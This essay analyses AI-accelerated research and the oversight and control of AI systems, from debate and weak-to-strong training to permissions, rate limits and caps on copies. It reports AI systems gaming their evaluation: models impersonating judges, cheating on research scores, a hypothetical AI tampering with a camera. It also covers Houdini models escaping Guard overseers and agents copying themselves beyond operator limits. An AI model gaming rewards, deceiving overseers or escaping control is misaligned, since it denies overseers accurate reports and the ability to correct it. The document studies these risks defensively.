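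Some mathematicians worry about formalising mathematics faster than people can understand it. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort but are deeply concerned by calls to formalise everything as fast as possible. They think that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. A library of formal mathematics needs definitions that fit together and that people can use, and a proof checker does not test for either.

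It also doesn't test whether a paper gives proper credit. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) describes complaints in August that OpenAI had broken academic norms. The company replied that it was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates to the paper. Settling such a dispute requires reading the earlier literature, and 722 new manuscripts create a lot more of that work.

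### Fields without a proof checker

In most fields, the nearest thing to a verifier is *peer review*, in which other researchers read a paper before a journal publishes it. Suppose a journal receives 1,000 papers a year and each needs two six-hour reviews, for a total of 12,000 hours. If AI makes papers easier to write and submissions rise fivefold, the journal needs 60,000 hours from the same number of qualified reviewers. The editor can reject four-fifths of the papers after a quick look, find less qualified reviewers, or ask the existing ones to spend just over an hour on each review instead of six.

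An author who can produce a plausible paper for a few dollars also loses less when it is rejected. The maintainers of curl had this problem with their bug bounty. They could run the program to check whether a reported flaw was real, but the reviewer of a medical paper can't repeat the trial.

Obvious AI text has already got past reviewers. Popular Science's *AI-generated nonsense is leaking into scientific journals* describes a search by the news site 404 Media for "As of my last knowledge update", a phrase typical of early chatbots. The search found 115 articles whose authors appeared to have pasted in a model's output. It could catch only authors who had not reread their own papers, so it does not show how many used AI more carefully. Using AI also does not make a paper wrong, since many researchers use it to improve their English.

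A more recent case shows that reviewers may learn little from looking at one paper at a time. *Paper mills* are businesses that produce dubious papers or sell places on the list of authors. In July 2026, after an investigation by Retraction Watch, the preprint server Research Square withdrew three manuscripts because their submitting author was involved in a paper-mill network. Major journals had already accepted other papers from the network. There is no evidence that AI wrote the papers, which makes the case more worrying, because peer review was failing to stop such papers even without large numbers of automated ones. The journalists exposed the network by looking at the people behind it, much as a platform has to compare accounts to find an influence operation.

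Journals could use AI reviewers to keep up, but these may share the blind spots of the model that wrote the paper. They would also see only the paper, so they could easily miss a mistake in an experiment's setup, like the one GPT-6 Astra made in Epoch AI's test.

### AI that does AI research

AI companies have a special reason to automate their own research, because a better AI can help build the next one. The mathematician I. J. Good described this loop in 1965. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) notes that some observers see the growing use of AI at leading companies as evidence that fully automated AI research is on the way.

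AI research is easier to check than medicine but harder to check than mathematics. A company can quickly measure whether a program runs faster. It can also measure whether a new training method makes a model better at predicting text, though a large test may take weeks and a lot of hardware. It has no comparable test of whether a model is honest or how it will behave in untested circumstances. If AI mainly speeds up research whose results are easy to measure, models may become more capable faster than researchers learn to make them safe. Some safety work also has measurable goals, such as blocking dangerous commands, and AI should speed that up too.

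In June 2026 Epoch AI divided AI research into over sixty tasks and rated how far current AI automates each one, from 0 to 5. It calls this a first attempt, and the ratings are its own judgements. The list is still useful because "AI does 90% of the research" can be true even if the remaining tasks take up most of the time. In Epoch AI's October and November tests on its own work, which includes research on AI, no model met the standard for employees.

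OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". FutureSearch gives a 43% chance that this announcement satisfies a strict version of the milestone, largely because it is unclear whether the system counts as autonomous. A system that needs a supervisor for a tenth of the work is useful, but the supervisor would still limit how fast the work gets done.

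Outsiders find it hard to judge how much AI is speeding up research inside a company. The research organisation METR had unusually good access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it.

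Anthropic's models started improving faster in late 2025. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, doubts that automated research was the cause. OpenAI's models sped up similarly in 2024, when the company introduced *reasoning models*, which it trained to work through problems step by step. AI agents were too weak at the time to have caused this speedup. Each company's rate of improvement on Epoch AI's general capability index roughly doubled, and did so only once. Anthropic may therefore have got the same benefit from the same kind of training a year later. This is a good objection, but AI may still have helped Anthropic to catch up.

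### A sudden improvement in prediction

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) reports the *pretraining loss* of 13 OpenAI models, going back to GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training. All 13 models were measured on the same text, taken from OpenAI's own code.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) used these data to calculate for METR that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. The new rate is based on less than a year of data, so it could easily change.

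Automated research would accelerate progress, but so would other things. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, and that when it solved the problem, around March 2026, it could apply two years of ordinary human research at once, along with unused computing power. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described one model from that time as the result of two years of research. gw doesn't claim that this explanation is definitely true, only that METR should have considered it. If it is right, the fast improvement should end once OpenAI has used up the backlog, whereas an acceleration due to automated research should continue, so another year of data would help to tell the two explanations apart.

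Broader measures of capability show no matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that the mismatch arises because models differ in how well they use longer answers. For example, a model might predict text much better than its predecessor but gain less from extra time to think. METR proposed this in a research note that it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

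Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss leaves out the second stage of training, *reinforcement learning*, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. A company could therefore make a model much better at research without changing the model's pretraining loss. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also published the company's loss curve and wrote that companies must avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight.

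### Whether the loop would speed up

A *software intelligence explosion* would happen if AI kept improving AI software at an increasing rate without more hardware. Duplication of work affects whether this is possible.

Suppose more efficient software lets the same chips run proportionally more AI researchers, and each doubling of all the research done so far multiplies that efficiency by 2<sup>*r*</sup>. The number of copies then also grows by a factor of 2<sup>*r*</sup>. Because *N* copies count as only *N*<sup>*k*</sup>, the pace of research rises by 2<sup>*rk*</sup>. The next doubling needs twice as much research as the last, so it takes

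2 / 2<sup>*rk*</sup> = 2<sup>1 − *rk*</sup>

times as long. Progress speeds up if *rk* is greater than 1 and slows down if it is less.

If *r* is 1.5 and there is no duplication, each doubling takes 71% as long as the one before. If *k* is 0.5 instead, each takes 119% as long, and the explosion never starts. These values are illustrative. The model assumes that better software provides more copies, but it might instead make each copy faster or better at research, which would avoid much of the duplication.

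Computing power may limit the loop too. A thousand times as many AI researchers would have a thousand times as many ideas, but they would have to test them on the same chips. Kaplan writes that better algorithms have contributed most of the recent growth in capabilities, which supports the idea that software can improve a great deal by itself. But he thinks computing power may still be the most important resource for AI research.

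Another objection is that many improvements work well only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a design that multiplies efficiency by 1.1 in a small run and by 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. Part of the past progress in algorithms might then have come from growth in hardware, and that part would stop if hardware stopped growing.

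Davidson, who studies the possibility of such an explosion at the research organisation Forethought, accepts that this counts against it. But he thinks the effect is small, because companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and the scale of training changes too little in that time to distort the result much. He admits he is guessing how companies take these measurements and asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

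### Anthropic's wait and its training delay

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that companies should slow the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, proposes legislation and describes some steps by Anthropic itself. The company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment (how well the model's behaviour matches what its developers intend). As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve future models.

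The wait deliberately restores some of the time that companies have a reason to remove because of Amdahl's law. People can use the wait to test a model before the model starts changing its successors. Amodei proposes a legal minimum of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, to prevent AI from building its successors without human involvement or understanding. He does not object to every use of AI in research, since Anthropic has used it for years to filter data and speed up calculations.

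The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled how much time these measures would gain. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The gain is presumably small mainly because the rest of Anthropic's research continues, so the company can use any improvements found in the meantime when pretraining starts in January.

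Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both views can be right, since a delay can use up much of one company's lead and still have little effect on when the first dangerous system appears, especially if its rivals continue. Some readers doubted that the pause set Anthropic back much. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would spend the time on their later training anyway, which is hard for outsiders to check.

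The 14-day wait would have more effect if companies kept it up. Lifland estimates that it would then postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. He estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months, and he considers even that wait too short. These estimates are medians of very wide ranges, and those for the longer wait generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement to a model.

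Researchers can keep using the previous model during a wait, so their work slows down instead of stopping. How much it slows depends on how often the company produces a better model. If it produces one every 180 days, a 14-day wait takes up 8% of the interval. If automated research cut the interval to 20 days, the same wait would take up 70% of it, and the company would have a much stronger reason to skip the wait.

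## Control measures that assume AI is more capable than its overseers

Waiting gives people more time to judge an AI's work, which helps only if they can judge it. *Scalable oversight* covers methods meant to let people supervise AI work that they could not judge unaided. Researchers have designed most of these methods for AI that is more capable than its overseers.

To see how much a control measure depends on the assumption that AI is more capable than its overseers, we can ask whether the measure would still have a purpose if an overseer with enough time could judge each piece of work as well as the AI that made it. For example, a manager might ask an AI critic to look for flaws in a contract because she doesn't understand contract law, or because she is a lawyer with 400 contracts to read by Friday. Parity assumes that the overseer is as good a judge as the AI, so only the second reason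 remains.

A control measure that would serve no purpose if AI and its overseers were equally capable may still be badly needed in practice, because AI is already better than most people at parts of mathematics and security.

### Debate

In *debate*, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes the simplest version. Both systems see a question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Each system is trained to win, and one wins only if the other loses.

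"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two AI systems, Alice and Bob, debating where a person should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge may not have known about express passports before the debate. The method depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, each system does best by being honest, because its opponent would expose a false answer.

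Debate is meant for a judge who couldn't find the flaw in an answer alone but can recognise it once somebody points it out. A judge as capable as the debaters could find it herself, given time, so debate can only save her labour, though it can save a great deal. Suppose Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are below a billion. A judge who tested one number a minute would need about 9,500 years of full-time work to check. In a debate, Alice also has to give the count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the halves is wrong too, and her opponent, Bob, points to it. They keep halving the disputed range, and after about 30 rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests.

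In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate the most a judge has to read. Alice writes out every step of a calculation, Bob points to a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the calculation consists of *s* simple logical operations, the judge needs to read at most log<sub>2</sub>(*s*) + 3 bits, which is 23 bits for a million operations.

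The proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited ability, so an honest Bob never misses an error. A Bob who is only as good as a competent professional will miss some, and if he is a copy of Alice he may share her blind spots. Most office work also doesn't break down into steps that a judge can check one at a time, so debate will probably save much less time on a marketing plan than on a calculation.

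Most experiments on debate have measured whether it makes judges more accurate, and the results suggest that the benefit depends on the debaters being better than the judge at evaluating answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. A strong model wrote an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. In three pairs, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points. It made no measurable difference in the other two, where the critic was about as good as the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

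The judges in those two pairs also checked the answers much less often once a critic had given its opinion. If human reviewers react the same way, a company that adds critics to save time may end up with less checking than before. Five pairs is a small sample, though, and the experiment didn't measure time saved. The critic's opening statement provided nearly all the benefit, so a busy judge could skip the rebuttals.

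*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested an alternative to debate in which two AI advisers work through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. With the weakest judge, this did 6.3% better than debate on average, but with two stronger judges it did 3.7% and 2.8% worse, perhaps because those judges could learn something from the advisers' conflict.

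Debate can help people judge claims about subjects they don't know well. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 participants, who chose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41% to 58%, which is only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Talking to a single AI adviser did not improve their accuracy. A weighted vote among several judges improved more, from 46% to 65%. AI judges gained less consistently. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall could be due to chance.

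### Judges that a model learns to fool

Debate may also reduce *reward hacking*, in which a model learns to score well by exploiting errors in the scoring. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on hard mathematics problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. The model's rewards rose while its accuracy fell. It had learned to add remarks that impersonated the judge, and by 60% of the way through training it did so in almost every answer.

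When the same model also trained as a critic of its own answers, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the researchers used the correct answers as the reward. But in early trials the critic won almost every argument simply by writing very long criticisms, until the researchers limited their length. An extra round of rebuttal helped only when the researchers weakened the judge further.

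A model can also fool a judge that is no weaker than itself. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models on school mathematics problems, mostly with judges at least as large as the model being trained. With a judge about six times the model's size, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. A larger judge accepted a solution in which every step was correct except the last, which gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31.

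Any adult who redid that sum would catch the mistake. Wang's judges had to answer yes or no without writing out their working, while the model in training had at least 9,600 attempts to find answers they would accept. The judges resembled a hurried reviewer more than an incapable one, so a critic who pointed to the last line would still be useful when the overseer is as capable as the AI. The judges were also tiny by 2026 standards, and the better ones were harder to fool, so a careful professional would presumably do much better.

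### Recursive reward modelling

A *reward model* learns from people's feedback to predict how they would rate a piece of work, and developers use its ratings to train an agent. This method fails when people can't evaluate the work. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposes solving this with *recursive reward modelling*. The user first trains an agent on a task that people can evaluate unaided. That agent then helps the user evaluate another agent on a harder task, and the user repeats the process with harder and harder tasks.

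For example, a user who wants to train an agent to write fantasy novels would have to read a whole novel to rate each attempt. Assistants could instead summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Most educated people could do this work, as the proposal points out. The user needs help because reading each novel takes too long, so the method would be just as useful if the AI were only as capable as the user.

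The proposal also covers work that the user could not evaluate at all, such as a program in machine code. An overseer who matches the AI's ability can read machine code as well as it can, so she would need assistants only to read it faster. She would also have to watch for one agent's mistakes leading to larger mistakes in the agents it helps to train, a problem the proposal leaves open.

### Weak-to-strong training

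In *weak-to-strong training*, a stronger model learns from answers provided by a weaker supervisor. Researchers hope that the stronger model can already do the task and will learn from the answers what people want, without copying the supervisor's mistakes.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this by using a small model in place of the human supervisor. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new examples and trained a large model, the "student", on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct answers, which gave a ceiling. They then calculated

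performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student is right 75% of the time and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. When a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap. It recovered nearly 80% when the researchers also encouraged it to make confident predictions. Results were much poorer on predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, a task closer to what a human supervisor would have to teach.

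This method has no purpose when the AI and its supervisor are equally capable, because the supervisor can supply correct answers. The 30 reviewers in the earlier example can examine 2,880 actions a day, so in 20 working days they could carefully label 57,600 actions for a developer to use in ordinary training. If the reviewers rushed, their labels would be weak. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) warns that a strong model can become confidently wrong on examples in its supervisor's blind spots, and hurried reviewers have blind spots too. But the developer could avoid this by asking for fewer labels and allowing more time for each.

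AI now does some of the research on this method. Anthropic gave the problem to nine copies of Claude, which closed more of the gap than human researchers did. The work suited them because they could see from a score right away whether an idea had worked. They also found unexpected ways to cheat on the score, and The Decoder reports that the gains disappeared in production.

### Eliciting hidden knowledge

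An AI may know something about its own work that its overseers can't see. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary AI that protects a diamond by operating complicated machinery while people watch through a camera. The AI predicts what the camera will show after each possible plan and chooses a plan whose video looks good. One such plan might let a thief take the diamond while the camera shows a false picture. To predict that video correctly, the AI must account for the tampering, so in some sense it knows the diamond is gone.

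Developers could add a *reporter*, a part of the model that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", and train it on simple cases in which people are sure of the answer. This training would not ensure honesty, because a reporter could pass it either by using the model's own information or by predicting what a person watching the video would believe. These methods give different answers only when the person is wrong, which is when an honest reporter matters most.

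The problem is hardest when the plan is too complicated for people to follow. If the AI is only as capable as its overseer, she could follow the plan given enough time, and an honest reporter would only save her the effort. But the AI might still have information that she lacks. A bookkeeper can hide theft from an equally clever auditor who never sees the relevant papers, however much time the auditor has. The natural remedy in such cases is a better record of what happened. Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on extra cameras, partly because cameras may fail against a sufficiently sophisticated system. That objection is much weaker when the AI is no more sophisticated than the people who install them.

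### Success rates at a stated gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often oversight succeeds as the capability gap grows. They had models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to keep control and a "Houdini" tries to escape it. They rated each model in both roles on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player 400 points ahead wins about 10 games in 11, and compared these ratings with the models' general ratings on a public leaderboard. The table gives the estimated success rates for oversight when the Houdini's general rating is 400 points higher than the Guard's.

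| Game | The Guard's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate appears to have by far the highest success rate, but a judge who tossed a coin would succeed 50% of the time. The other rates are low even though the calculation assumes that the Guard can work through intermediate models, each of which oversees a slightly stronger one. Some other schemes also use a weaker, more trusted model to monitor a stronger one.

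These rates are uncertain because the researchers projected them from straight lines fitted to the results. In the Backdoor Code games the models actually played, even the strongest Houdinis did not do significantly better than 50% against the weakest Guards. The Houdinis were also following instructions to misbehave, and a model pursuing its own aims might behave differently.

Engels and colleagues consider only cases in which the overseen system, the Houdini, is more capable than its overseer, the Guard, because they hold that oversight is unnecessary if a trusted Guard is already stronger. That may be reasonable when one Guard watches one Houdini, but a Guard with time to examine only 2% of the work will miss most of what happens, however capable it is. None of the four games has one Guard watching a thousand Houdinis.

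### Thresholds that measure one copy

AI companies' safety frameworks use *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability at which a company promises stronger safeguards, such as OpenAI's "Critical" rating for cybersecurity. A threshold that required a model to outdo the best human experts would not apply to a model that only matched them. A threshold based on the harm a model could do would still be useful, because a company needs to know whether its model can break into networks even if some people can too.

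A test of one copy may miss what a thousand copies can do. Suppose a framework requires safeguards once a model succeeds in half its attempts at an attack. A model that succeeds 1% of the time is far below the threshold. But 1,000 independent attempts have a better than 99.99% chance of at least one success, and a verifier, if there is one, can identify it. Similarly, a model that is only as persuasive as an ordinary scammer would stay below any threshold for exceptional persuasion, even if criminals could use it to hold a million conversations for $500,000.

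A company could instead base the threshold on what the model achieves with a fixed budget, such as $100,000 of computing. The budget needs a limit because a model with any chance of success would cross the threshold if given unlimited attempts. This would extend existing practice only modestly, since the UK's AI Security Institute already gives models several attempts at its simulated attacks and reports what a run costs. But testing thousands of attempts would be expensive, and extrapolating from a few is risky because copies may share blind spots.

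The company should also test teams of agents, because Anthropic found that teams produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did.

The amount of work an AI does also matters for safety cases. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) outlines an argument that a superhuman AI researcher would not sabotage its company's work, for example by producing false results. The argument makes four claims: the AI has become good at debate, success at debate means that it is mostly honest, it will stay about as honest once deployed, and its work can tolerate some errors. The last claim would matter just as much for human-level AI running in many fast copies, because a laboratory that can tolerate one false result a week may not be able to tolerate a thousand a day.

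### A group that is smarter than its overseers

So far, the test has separated a lack of ability from a lack of time. A serious objection is that this distinction fails when many copies work together. A well-organised group can do things that none of its members could do or even judge alone, as a company can build an airliner that no single engineer fully understands. If parity-level copies can form such a group, and it is much larger and faster than the group of people overseeing it, the overseers face something collectively smarter than they are, even though no copy is cleverer than a person. Debate and the other methods would then be needed for their original purpose.

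The premise that copies can form such a group is open to doubt. *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026), a friendly but polemical response to an essay in *Science*, describes the idea that AI agents will soon form a collective superintelligence as one of the AI industry's narratives. Groups of agents have also done badly in several experiments, for instance by all choosing the same service and leaving another idle. But dozens of agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days once they had a good way to divide the work, so the premise is probably true for at least some tasks.

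People also supervise groups that know more than they do. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* asks whether controlling such a group requires limiting how well it thinks, or whether some kinds of control keep working as the group gets smarter. Courts and auditors supervise companies they could not run themselves. However, courts and auditors are also organisations, and the companies they supervise don't work 50 times as fast as they do.

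A better reply is that a group of equals has to divide its work, and people can judge the parts. Each part came from a copy with no more than human ability, using whatever the other copies sent it, so a person with the same material and enough time could judge it. Enough people could judge all the parts. An aviation regulator can approve an airliner this way without employing anyone who understands the whole aircraft. On this view the overseers are short of labour, as the journal editor with ten thousand papers was. Adding more people would not help them oversee a single mind whose individual steps of reasoning were beyond them.

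### When every part looks harmless

The reply works well for a mathematical proof, which is sound if every step is sound. Many other kinds of work lack this property. Suppose agents make three changes to a company's software. The first lets support staff see a customer's screen, which helps them solve problems. The second gives outside contractors the same access as support staff, because the company is short of people. The third stops contractors' passwords from expiring, after complaints about lockouts. A reviewer could reasonably approve each change, but together they let anyone who once worked there as a contractor watch customers' screens.

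Spending more time on each change separately would not reveal the problem, because the problem lies in the combination of changes. If agents make 1,000 changes, there are about 166 million possible groups of three. Examining each group for five minutes would take one person nearly 8,000 years. A good engineer would cut the number enormously by looking only at changes that affect the same part of the system, but she would have to know which parts affect one another.

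AI critics could be especially valuable here. Finding the dangerous combination may take a very long search, but once a critic has identified the three changes, a person can confirm the danger in a few minutes. The critic would not have to be cleverer than the reviewer, but it would need access to all the changes and would have to report what it found.

Summaries can hide problems too. A manager who can't read the work of 1,000 agents will rely on summaries of it, and probably on summaries of those summaries. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that a summary can reverse the meaning of its source by leaving something out, even if every statement in it is true. It cites a finding that 3.45% of AI-written clinical summaries contained omissions. If each of four layers of summary had that chance of dropping a particular warning, the warning would have a 13% chance of never reaching the manager.

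Someone also has to check that the list of parts is complete. If the user in the novel example has assistants check the plot, grammar and characters, nobody checks whether the story copies another book. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* warns that an agent may do anything with an aspect of the task that nobody evaluates. It suggests having one agent propose how to divide the evaluation and another look for omissions, which helps only if the second agent thinks of what the first one forgot.

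Finally, a group may develop ideas that outsiders have to learn before they can judge any part of its work. Agents that work together for a year at ten times human speed could build up a decade's worth of methods and private vocabulary. A competent newcomer could eventually learn these, but if that takes her two years and the company needs a decision this week, she can judge the work no better than a history teacher can judge an algebra paper.

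Whether the objection holds therefore depends largely on how a group works. People who run AI agents can use the permissions, logs and limits covered in the next section to require agents to work in small, documented parts and to restrict which copies exchange work. This will probably make the group slower and less inventive, and the company will have to decide how much speed and inventiveness to give up so that its reviewers can still follow the work.

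## Control measures needed even between equals

Banks, armies and laboratories have long had to control people who are as clever as their supervisors. A bank clerk who enters a large payment cannot also approve it, and a branch manager can lend only up to a fixed amount. The US Air Force put the launch keys for its land-based nuclear missiles too far apart for one officer to turn both. A laboratory may forbid anyone to work alone with a dangerous virus. Auditors check the records afterwards, and courts can make an employer pay for harm its staff cause. None of these controls requires supervisors to have better judgement than their staff, so they make as much sense for human-level AI as for people.

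### What employees have and copies lack

Reid and colleagues argue that organisations can extend many of these controls to AI agents. Narrow permissions, separate approval and audit trails all carry over, and some controls work better on software. A company can record everything an agent does and cancel its access after each task, which few employees would tolerate. It can also replay a suspicious case with one detail changed to see whether the agent acts differently, a test it cannot run on an employee.

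Other controls depend on human traits, such as fear of punishment. A cashier who steals $200 risks a job that pays $40,000 a year, so even a 1% chance of dismissal outweighs the gain. An agent has no salary or career to lose, and its identity may last only one session. Punishment therefore has to deter whoever runs the agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

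Recruiting people for a crime also takes time and luck. Suppose a fraud needs 20 employees, and each has an independent 10% chance of reporting it when asked to join. The chance that nobody reports it is 12%. If the 20 are instead copies of one model that always respond alike, the chance is 90%. For the same reason, an army of copies might all obey an order that some human soldiers would refuse. This uniformity can also help, because every copy will refuse if the developer has trained the model to refuse reliably. But an organisation cannot count on one copy to object when the others do not.

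The measures in the table do not depend on an agent's fear or conscience. Most of them also limit harm from honest mistakes.

| Measure | Problem it mainly addresses | Main cost | How it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Speed, correlated failure | Setting permissions, stalled work | One agent uses another's authority |
| Separate approval | Correlated failure | A second check on each action | The approver shares the fault or is tired |
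| Rate limits | Volume, speed, repeated attempts | Less work done | The user opens more accounts |
| Caps on copies | Volume, repeated attempts | Less work done | Copies run on other hardware |
| Reversible actions | Speed | Storage, delay | Others act on the result first |
| Agent identity, proof of personhood | Repeated attempts | Administration, loss of privacy | People steal or rent identities |
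| Tamper-resistant logs | Volume, correlated failure | Storage, loss of privacy | Nobody reads them, or they have gaps |
| Staged release | Correlated failure | Later benefits | The fault is too rare for a small trial |
| Restricted access | Repeated attempts | Honest users lose out | Theft, or an equally good open model |
| Incident reporting | Correlated failure | Embarrassment, lawsuits | Companies report late or never |

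### Limiting what each copy can do

*Least privilege* means giving an agent access only to what its current task needs. Suppose a company holds a million customer records and runs 1,000 agents, each of which needs 50 records a day. If every agent can read everything, an attacker who tricks one of them can copy all the records. If each agent can read only its own 50, then even if nobody notices the attack, the attacker gets 50 records that day, or 50,000 if the same trick works on every copy.

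Somebody has to work out which permissions each agent needs, though. An agent with too few will keep stopping to ask for more, adding to the requests that tire reviewers. Least privilege also fails if one agent can use another's authority. In a *confused deputy* failure, an agent that isn't allowed to make payments asks one that is, and the second agent assumes a person has approved the request. Reid and colleagues recommend narrowing permissions each time one agent passes work to another, and checking them again at every sensitive action. In their example, an agent spends several days negotiating to buy servers. Partway through, its owner realises he authorised $20,000 when he meant $10,000, and lowers the limit. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes the deal for more than the new limit.

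With *separate approval*, the agent that prepares a payment cannot release it. If the approver is another copy of the same model, it may make the same mistake, and a human may approve the payment without checking it. A simple program can do better at some checks because it uses different evidence. For example, it could block any payment to a bank account that was not in the company's records the day before. The program does not read the invoice, so a persuasive invoice cannot affect the result. But it would delay every first payment to a new supplier, and it would be useless if the agents could add accounts to the records themselves.

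### Limiting numbers and speed

A *rate limit* caps how many actions, copies or transactions a system allows in a given time. Suppose an attacker needs 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of getting into a system. If each account is limited to ten attempts a day, this takes 300 days with one account. With 1,000 accounts it takes only about seven hours, so the limit works only if the system can tell that the same attacker controls them.

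Spending limits designed for individual employees have to cover all copies of an AI together. A bank may safely let each of its few clerks spend $1,000 a day without approval. If it gives 1,000 copies the same limit, one shared mistake can cost $1 million in a day. A joint budget of $20,000 would prevent this if each agent reserves money before spending it. Otherwise, all 1,000 agents can check the balance in the same second, see $20,000 left and spend $1,000 each.

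Rate limits also reduce how much work gets done, so a company will want tight limits on actions that can do serious harm, such as payments, and loose limits on reading files.

Agents that can start other agents need a cap on copies too. If every new agent starts two more, one agent becomes 2,047 after ten rounds. Agents started this way may keep running after the operator stops the agent that started them. Reid and colleagues recommend passing every stop order on to them, setting an expiry time for each agent and capping the total. These limits apply only on the operator's systems, so an agent that copied itself to other hardware would escape them. Blycha and colleagues cite an October 2026 warning from Anthropic that models may be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre.

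Reversible actions give people time to correct a fast agent. An agent can save a draft instead of sending it, or keep the old version of a file. This takes little extra effort for most office work, but an action is much harder to reverse once others have relied on its result. Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share files and a group chat. One agent invented a list of 93 contacts and asked a second agent to look it up. The second agent created an empty file with a matching name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days while people repeatedly told them it was not real. Deleting the file would have been easy, but the agents had also stored the false claim in their memories.

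### Knowing who acted

If 50 agents share one login, their operator cannot tell which one made a bad payment, or cut off that agent without stopping the other 49. Each agent therefore needs its own identity, which should also name the person or company responsible for it. The technology to do this inside one company already exists. Cancelling an identity that outsiders rely on is harder, because somebody has to tell everyone who might accept it. Current decentralised systems avoid this problem by making credentials expire quickly, which does not suit an agent that runs for months.

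*Proof of personhood* is evidence that a distinct human being stands behind an account. With such evidence required, one operator would find it much harder to pose as the 500 residents who objected to a tram line. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents, or about 88 agents per person. Readers who knew this would give much less weight to an opinion's popularity there.

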